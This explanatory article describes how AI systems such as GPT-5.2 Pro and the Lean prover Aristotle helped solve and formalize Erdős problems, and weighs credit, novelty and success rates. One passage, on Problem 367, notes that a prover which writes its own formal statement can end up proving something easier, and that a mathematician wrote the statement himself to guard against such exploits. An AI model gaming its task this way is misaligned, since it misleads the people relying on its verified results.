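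For each prime p up to 2k, the proof then rules out any m with fewer than half the expected number of large digits among roughly the lowest nine-tenths of its digits. The Chernoff bound, a standard estimate for repeated random trials, shows that this excludes only a tiny share of numbers. The proof also rules out any m for which one of the next k numbers is divisible by a far higher power of p than usual. These are rare too, because for each i, m + i is a multiple of pʲ for only one m in every pʲ. When M is large enough, the values excluded for all these primes do not fill the range from M to 2M, so at least one m passes every test. Repeating this with larger and larger M gives infinitely many triples, and k/log n tends to c. The argument shows that a suitable m exists but does not construct one.

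The value of c hardly matters in these estimates, which suggests that the theorem could be stronger. Tao pointed out on the forum that the same argument works for k up to exp(c√(log n)) for some small constant c. This bound grows faster than any power of log n.

### What Aristotle contributed

GPT-5.2 Pro supplied the idea of the proof and the main repair. Barreto chose the problem, asked the question that prompted the repair, and passed the argument to Aristotle. Forum participants decided which statement was worth proving. Aristotle wrote the Lean proof, and eWeek's *GPT-5.2 Just Solved a 30-Year Math Problem* also credits Aristotle with correcting gaps in the arguments it received.

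That formalization took considerable work. Kummer's theorem was already in Mathlib, but the Lean file has its own lemmas for the Chernoff bound, the digit counts and the sums over primes. A human specialist would have had to write these lemmas or find them elsewhere. On 6 January, Boris Alexeev ran Aristotle on its own proof to simplify it, and Sothanaphan worked from this shorter version.

So Aristotle deserves credit for the formal proof and any gaps it filled, but GPT-5.2 Pro made the mathematical discovery. Sothanaphan's subtitle, "a writeup of Aristotle's Lean proof", could easily mislead readers about this, although he credits both systems in his abstract.

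### How new the result was

KoishiChan, a forum user who had often found earlier solutions to problems that AI was thought to have solved first, searched for one to Problem 728 and found none. This is some evidence of novelty but not a good measure of difficulty. Tao noted that Erdős had misformulated the problem and that the site's community had reconstructed the intended version only in the previous few months, which helps explain why nobody had published a solution.

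The method was not new. Erdős had posed a related problem in the journal *Elemente der Mathematik* in 1968. The published solutions showed that for almost all n, the product of the next few numbers after n divides C(2n, n), where "few" means a small multiple of log n. In 2015, the number theorist Carl Pomerance proved that for each fixed k, m + k divides C(2m, m) for almost all m. He also used Kummer's theorem and the idea that the digits of m behave as if they were random. Sothanaphan notes that the AI proof differs from Pomerance's in that k grows with m and the divisor is C(m + k, k) instead of the single number m + k.

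Forum users asked Pomerance about the proof, and he replied on 11 January that he could probably get a similar result by modifying his own argument, using a lemma identical to the one about cancelling k!. He then proved in *Remarks on the Middle Binomial Coefficient* (Pomerance, 2026) that, for almost all m, C(m + k, k) divides C(2m, m) for all k up to exp(0.8√(log m)). This limit is about 190,000 when m is 10¹⁰⁰, although the theorem doesn't guarantee the result for any particular m. He dated the note 27 January, just over three weeks after Barreto's first announcement. The note shows that the solution to 728 was a short step from his 2015 article, though he already knew that the answer was yes and might not have solved the problem unprompted.

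Barreto agrees about the resemblance. The Google DeepMind paper, which he co-wrote, lists 728 among the problems that AI solved autonomously but reports that he stressed how closely the argument follows earlier human ones. Feng and colleagues say the solution appears "inspired by previous work of Pomerance". They warn more generally of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces something from its training data without attribution. Nobody has shown whether GPT-5.2 Pro drew on Pomerance's article for 728 or arrived at the method independently.

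According to the same paper, it is highly plausible that people had already found all the AI solutions not yet traced to the literature, perhaps as special cases of more general results, and had not thought them worth publishing. This is less convincing for Problem 728 than for most of the others, because the right question had hardly been available to answer.

Tao judged that AI had solved the problem "more or less autonomously", after some feedback on an initial attempt, and in the spirit of what Erdős intended. He called this a milestone and a real increase in capability. In March he added a note about Pomerance's work, but maintained that the AI solution was the first to address the problem explicitly. Problem 728 fits well with the wider pattern he described in mid-January, a trade-off between how much of a solution came from AI and how difficult or novel it was. He said the fully autonomous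 solutions were short and mostly followed a standard technique.

### Rewriting the proof for human readers

Tao was more interested in how quickly people could now use AI to write and rewrite explanations of the proof. A readable paper normally takes so long to write that authors avoid reorganizing it later, partly for fear of introducing errors. Tao thought that people, including those who hadn't come up with the proof, could use a language model to draft many versions for different readers and a proof assistant to check the arguments. He still wanted humans to write the essential parts of the official version.

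Sothanaphan's paper is a good example of what Tao had in mind. ChatGPT wrote a large fraction of the text and helped extract a readable argument from the Lean file. Sothanaphan then substantially rewrote parts of it and checked everything by hand, to the standard of his own journal submissions. By 27 January the paper also included a survey of related work and new results with the same constants as Pomerance's. ChatGPT drafted the proofs of those results, which improve the estimate of the expected number of carries by accounting for carries from one digit to the next. Lean had checked the original theorem but not these additions, so for them readers depend on Sothanaphan's checking.

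### Problems 729, 401 and 397

Barreto and a forum user called Leeham soon used ChatGPT and Aristotle to solve the closely related Problem 729. Problem 729 asks whether a + b can exceed n by any given multiple of log n if a!·b! divides n! "apart from small primes". This means that the denominator of n!/(a!·b!), in lowest terms, may contain only primes below some limit that depends on the multiple.

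This time there is no k! on the right-hand side, so the carries must also cover the exponent of p in k!, which is at most k/(p − 1). A typical m has spare carries on the order of log m / log p. Since k is a multiple of log m, these are enough once p is large, and the problem allows divisibility to fail at smaller primes. The solution dates from 10 January, and a solution to Problem 401, a more precise version of the same question, followed on 11 January.

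Sothanaphan later derived all three results from one general theorem, so they are better understood as one advance than as three independent ones. Feng and colleagues counted eight Erdős problems that language models had fully and autonomously solved by late January, including these three.

Problem 397 did not keep its status as a new result. It asks whether a product of central binomial coefficients, the numbers C(2m, m), can equal another product of them in only finitely many ways, if all the values of m are different. One such equality is

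C(4, 2) · C(12, 6) · C(98, 49) = C(6, 3) · C(8, 4) · C(100, 50).

It belongs to an infinite family. For any whole number r of at least 2, let s = 8r² + 8r + 1. Then

C(2r, r) · C(4r + 4, 2r + 2) · C(2s, s) = C(2r + 2, r + 1) · C(4r, 2r) · C(2s + 2, s + 1).

One can check this using the identity C(2m + 2, m + 1) = (4 − 2/(m + 1)) · C(2m, m). The example above is the case r = 2.

In January, Neel Somani prompted GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Problem 397, and Aristotle formalized the result. eWeek reported that Tao had accepted the proof and presented it as part of a wave of autonomous solutions that included 728 and 729. But Aletheia had already found the same counterexample in December, and 397 later turned out to be a variant of a problem from the 2012 selection test for China's Mathematical Olympiad team. Feng and colleagues classify their own solution as an independent rediscovery.

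## Aristotle as a tool for formalization and collaboration, and its record

Mathematicians used Aristotle more often to formalize arguments that someone else had found than to find new ones. For Problem 367, it formalized a human disproof in Lean. For Problem 1026, it found a proof itself, which people then explained and extended.

### Problem 367: formalizing a human disproof

The powerful part of a number is what remains after removing every prime that divides it exactly once. The powerful part of 50 is 25, that of 10 is 1, and that of 72 is 72. Erdős asked whether, for every fixed k, the product of the powerful parts of k consecutive numbers starting at n stays below a constant multiple of n², or at least below n to a power only slightly above 2. In November 2025, Wouter van Doorn, a regular contributor to Bloom's site, proposed a disproof of the stronger bound.

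Three consecutive numbers are enough to disprove it. The equation x² − 8y² = 1 has infinitely many whole-number solutions, starting with x = 3, y = 1 and x = 17, y = 6. For each solution, the consecutive numbers n = 8y² and n + 1 = x² equal their own powerful parts. Their product exceeds n², so the powerful part of the third number, x² + 1, only needs to grow without limit.

For the j-th solution, x² + 1 equals 2·P(2j − 1)·P(2j + 1), where P(1), P(2) and so on are the Pell numbers 1, 2, 5, 12, 29, … (each is twice the previous one plus the one before that). P(3) is 5, and multiplying the index by 5 adds another factor of 5, so 25 divides P(15) and 125 divides P(75). When 2j + 1 is 15, 75, 375 and so on, n + 2 is therefore divisible by higher and higher powers of 5. These powers grow in proportion to log n, which makes the whole product at least about n² log n. In the first case, n is 13,051,463,048,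 or 8 × 40,391², n + 1 is 114,243², and n + 2 is divisible by 25, while log n is about 23.3.

Van Doorn's disproof relied on an unproved identity. Tao gave the problem to Google's reasoning model Gemini Deep Think, which proved the identity in about ten minutes and confirmed the rest of the argument. By Tao's account, quoted in dwohnitmok's *AI-Assisted Mathematical Problem Solving*, he then spent half an hour turning the model's proof into a more elementary one by hand. Alexeev used Aristotle to complete the Lean version in two to three hours. He wrote the final statement himself "to guard against AI exploits", since a system that writes the statement it has to prove can end up proving something easier.

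Van Doorn supplied the disproof, and Aristotle added certainty by formalizing it. Few people would have spent weeks formalizing this result, but an afternoon's work is little enough to make such checks routine.

### Problem 1026: piles of coins

Erdős's wording of Problem 1026 was vague, so contributors to the site had to settle on a precise question, which can be stated as a game. Alice divides some coins into n piles and sets them in a row. Bob may take any selection of piles whose sizes, read from left to right, only go up or only go down. What share of the coins can he be sure of getting, however Alice arranges them?

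With four piles, the answer is half. If Alice makes piles of 25, 24, 27 and 26 coins, Bob's best choice is 27 and 26, which gives him 53 of the 102 coins. She can bring his share as close to half as she likes by using larger, more nearly equal piles. More generally, with k² piles, Alice can hold him to about 1/k of the coins. Proving that she can never do better is the hard part. Alexeev gave this case to Aristotle in December 2025, and it produced a Lean proof that recast the game as a problem about packing rectangles.

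Each pile of size x can be pictured as a square of side x with its top right corner at the point (a, b), where a is the most coins Bob can collect in an upward selection ending at that pile and b is the most he can collect in a downward selection ending there. No two of these squares overlap. If the later of two piles is larger, Bob can add it to the best upward selection ending at the earlier one, so its square lies entirely to the right of the earlier square. If it is smaller, he can add it to the best downward selection ending at the earlier one, so its square lies entirely above.

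Alice's four piles give these squares:

| Pile | 25 | 24 | 27 | 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal range | 0 to 25 | 0 to 24 | 25 to 52 | 25 to 51 |
| Vertical range | 0 to 25 | 25 to 49 | 0 to 27 | 27 to 53 |

All of them fit in a box of side S, where S is Bob's best total, here 53, so their combined area is at most S². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of the total number of coins is at most n times that area. Bob therefore always gets at least 1/√n of the coins, which is 1/k when n = k².

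This bound is not exact for other numbers of piles. Tao searched for good divisions with up to 16 piles using AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models repeatedly rewrite programs to improve a score. With six piles, equal sizes would give Bob half, but Alice can do better by making one pile twice as large as the others. In the row 102, 101, 100, 200, 103, 104, Bob's best is 309 of 710 coins, close to 3/7. The results suggested that for k² + 2a + 1 piles, with a between −k and k, Bob's share is k/(k² + a).

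AlphaEvolve's examples show only that Alice can limit Bob to these values. Lawrence Wu noticed that the other half followed from work on another Erdős question, Problem 106, about the greatest total side length of n squares packed into a unit square. Jineon Baek, Junnosuke Koizumi and Takahiro Ueoro had already found that maximum for squares with sides parallel to the unit square's, and their bound matches the formula. KoishiChan derived Aristotle's case from a classical theorem of Erdős and George Szekeres on monotone sequences.

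A day later, a 2016 paper turned up that already contained Aristotle's result. Aristotle's proof was correct and answered the question people had agreed on. It was still useful, because the packing argument led to the link with Problem 106 and so to an answer for every number of piles. Tao's account on his blog that month is mostly about this chain of contributions, in which no single person or program did most of the work.

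### From a known proof to a checked one

Alexeev also developed a routine for problems that mathematicians had already solved on paper. He asks ChatGPT to explain the known proof in detail, because research papers often skip steps. He passes the explanation to Aristotle, which writes a Lean proof. Lean then checks the result against the statement in Formal Conjectures. This last step matters most for fidelity, because the statement doesn't come from Aristotle. The check still depends on the statements in Formal Conjectures being correct, and some, such as the one for Problem 480, had already turned out to be faulty.

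The same division of labour can produce new results. Van Doorn, Li and Tang (2026), in *Optimal Bounds for an Erdős Problem on Matching Integers to Distinct Multiples*, determined how many members of a set of m positive integers can always be paired with distinct multiples of themselves in any open interval twice as long as the largest member. They proved that this number is the smaller of m and 2√m rounded up, so a set of 100 integers guarantees only 20 pairs. ChatGPT proposed the strategy, and Aristotle made the detailed argument rigorous and verified it in Lean. The authors wrote the published proofs themselves.

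Aristotle also continued to find proofs on its own, though the clearest examples involve Harmonic's staff. In *Global Product Intersection Sets in Semigroups* (2026), Pietro Monticone of Harmonic describes asking it for two characterizations that together would answer Problems 10 and 11 on a published list. It then found that Problems 4 and 7 followed from what it had already proved. The prompt did not define "asymptotically strictly decreasing", and Aristotle used a stronger definition than the list intended. Both definitions lead to the same answer, and the Lean code includes a proof of this.

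In October 2026, *Positivity and negativity for h-bases for n* reported a similar discovery in additive number theory. Van Doorn and Monticone used Aristotle to obtain the first proofs of the paper's comparison results. Melvyn Nathanson then studied those proofs, asked Aristotle about its reasoning through its conversational interface, and developed new proofs that use some of its methods. Such work takes time, and it still has to be done after someone announces that Lean has accepted a file.

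### Counting successes and failures

Tao started a community wiki to record what AI had contributed to the Erdős problems. In early January 2026 it listed 32 proofs that AI had formalized, 28 of them with Aristotle. It listed Aristotle for only two previously open problems, with a partial solution to 124 and a full solution to 728 that also used GPT-5.2 Pro.

*From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey with Tao among its senior authors, counted the entries again using data up to 30 June. The wiki's maintainers stopped updating it after that date.

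| Kind of AI contribution | Problems |
|---|---|
| AI alone, no comparable literature found | 57 |
| AI alone, comparable literature found afterwards | 24 |
| AI alone, building on known literature | 37 |
| Collaboration with significant human involvement | 116 |
| Formalization | 184 |

The categories overlap and include partial, incorrect and unverified results, so the rows cannot be added up. Formalizations clearly multiplied in the first half of the year, but the survey doesn't separate entries by tool, so we cannot assume that Aristotle's earlier share of 28 out of 32 holds for the 184.

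Entries also move between categories. In January, Neel Somani used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Problem 281, and Tao called it "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of AI solving an open problem, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*. Someone then found an earlier solution. A Hacker News commenter noted that the wiki's editors had moved the entry to a different section. Tao still considered the new proof "rather different" from earlier ones. According to the wiki, the "open" label is provisional because earlier solutions may turn up.

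It also warns that a bare count of solutions is hard to interpret because the problems differ in difficulty by several orders of magnitude. In *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the paper on Epoch AI's benchmark, Bloom writes that many of the problems AI had solved were obscure and were solved with "straightforward modifications of well-known techniques". His main exceptions are Problems 90, 146 and 183, all solved by OpenAI's models.

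Tao is also concerned that an AI's proof may be correct without explaining where its ideas come from, how they compare with earlier work or what else they might be used for, as a human author normally would. Problem 728 showed how much of this explanation other people may have to supply.

Tao also cautions that people publicize successes and rarely report failures. Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven tried to correct for this with a database of AI attempts at Erdős problems, which showed a success rate of one to two percent, with most successes among the easier problems. Google DeepMind's survey of 700 problems with Aletheia addressed 13, a similar rate of about 1.9%, but Jiang and colleagues point out that this isn't a rate of proof. Eight of the 13 solutions were already in the literature, which leaves five apparently new ones, or 0.7%.

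Wrong answers were a larger burden than these rates suggest. Experts graded 200 of Aletheia's candidate solutions and found only 6.5% "meaningfully correct", a figure *LeanMarathon* cites (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026). They argue that Lean closes this gap, but it catches only faulty proofs, not misread problems. AlphaProof Nexus, which searches for proofs directly in Lean, solved 9 of 353 Erdős problems, or about 2.5%.

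None of these rates is for Aristotle alone. A test outside research mathematics gives some idea of how it handles machine-written statements. *Euclean* (2026) presents a system that translates geometry problems into Lean and reports the results of running Aristotle on 100 of the translations. Aristotle refuted some of them and others were faulty in some other way, 56 in total. It proved 25 of the remaining 44, which had no known defect, and left 19 unresolved, so the translations were a bigger obstacle than the proofs.

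### Aristotle beside general models

By the middle of 2026, other people were routinely using Aristotle. One example is lean-eval, a public leaderboard of hard formalization problems on Lean's website. Its author prepared many of the problems with Aristotle and two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. He also used Aristotle to filter out easy problems, usually dropping any that it solved in a single query. He acknowledges that this handicaps Aristotle, so a low score on the leaderboard would be weak evidence of how it compares with its rivals.

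The unit distance problem, number 90 on Bloom's site, was a much larger test. The problem is to find the maximum number of pairs among n points in the plane that can be exactly 1 apart. Erdős conjectured in 1946 that this number never exceeds n^(1 + C/log log n) for some constant C, so the extra exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved this with arrangements that have at least n^(1 + δ) such pairs for a fixed δ above zero. Erdős's best arrangements came from the Gaussian integers, the numbers a + bi where a and b are whole numbers. OpenAI explains that the new proof replaces them with number systems that have richer symmetries and so produce many more unit distances.

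Levent Alpöge wrote a one-page disproof that uses simpler mathematics but gives up the fixed δ. It shows that for every C, some large sets of n points have more than n^(1 + C/log log n) unit distances, enough to refute Erdős's conjecture. On 11 June, Claude, Aristotle and Codex formalized Alpöge's version in one working day, directed from a single Claude Code session, according to Reservoir's *The uniform-constant Erdős unit-distance conjecture is false*. The project took the prime number theorem from an existing Lean library, and its maintainers later moved the reusable algebra into another library, TauCeti. The description does not break down the work by system, so Aristotle's share is unknown.

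OpenAI's stronger result needed class field theory, a deep part of number theory that Lean's libraries largely lacked. The start-up Logical Intelligence had a formal version within a week of the announcement, but it assumed the key theorem. On 26 June, Alexeev, who by then worked at OpenAI, announced a complete formal version. He had used OpenAI's Sol model, which wrote 1.2 million lines of Lean in three weeks, as Kevin Buzzard recounts in Xena Project's *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (2026). By comparison, Mathlib has 2.3 million lines, written over nine years. The code for the formal version is public in plby's *Erdos90*.

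Alexeev had been Aristotle's most productive user on the Erdős problems, so his switch to another tool may be a sign that the new one is better. But he was also working for the company that made it, so his choice is not a neutral comparison. Zhang and colleagues made a more neutral comparison. They gave Aristotle two recent papers on Erdős problems, and it failed to complete either after tens of hours. Their own system, LeanMarathon, runs many copies of GPT-5.5 and formalized all seven target theorems for about $1,070 in tokens.

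Much of the difference seems to come from how LeanMarathon organizes the work. One agent splits the paper into small lemmas, another checks that the main statements match the paper, and others prove the lemmas in parallel or repair faulty ones. This process caught a typical misformalization in Problem 1196. Lean gives a divergent infinite sum the value 0, so the formal bound held trivially for divergent series until an agent added the missing hypothesis. LeanMarathon also found and repaired a gap in one of the published proofs. Zhang and colleagues tested Aristotle on only two papers, as a baseline for their own system, but its failure is hard to dismiss because it got stuck on the same steps that needed the most repairs in LeanMarathon.

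For Erdős Problem 728, GPT-5.2 Pro needed Aristotle to formalize its proof. Eight months later, in August, an internal general-purpose OpenAI model proved ten results, including solutions to Erdős Problems 146, 180 and 183, and then formalized each argument in Lean, as described in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Finding all ten would have cost roughly $2,000 at the prices OpenAI charges for Sol.

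Jiang and colleagues describe still larger projects. A team of Claude agents formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days with occasional human direction. In September, OpenAI released a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. It constructs a fluid flow, driven by a smooth force, whose velocity becomes unbounded in finite time. OpenAI's agents took 88 hours to find the argument, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 to formalize and verify it. That month, the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a prize for the problem, called the problem "apparently" settled and said it would not hurry its evaluation.

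OpenAI's October collection contains 719 manuscripts, selected from attempts at about 4,000 problems and formalized in Lean to varying degrees. The company withdrew three after a shared sign error invalidated a construction they relied on. Checking a complete argument in Lean catches that kind of mistake, so demand for formalization has grown with the number of proofs.

General models have also begun to solve hard Erdős problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems Bloom selected in August had solutions by 29 October, many of them from OpenAI's collection. Bloom estimates that before that, AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of the same calibre.
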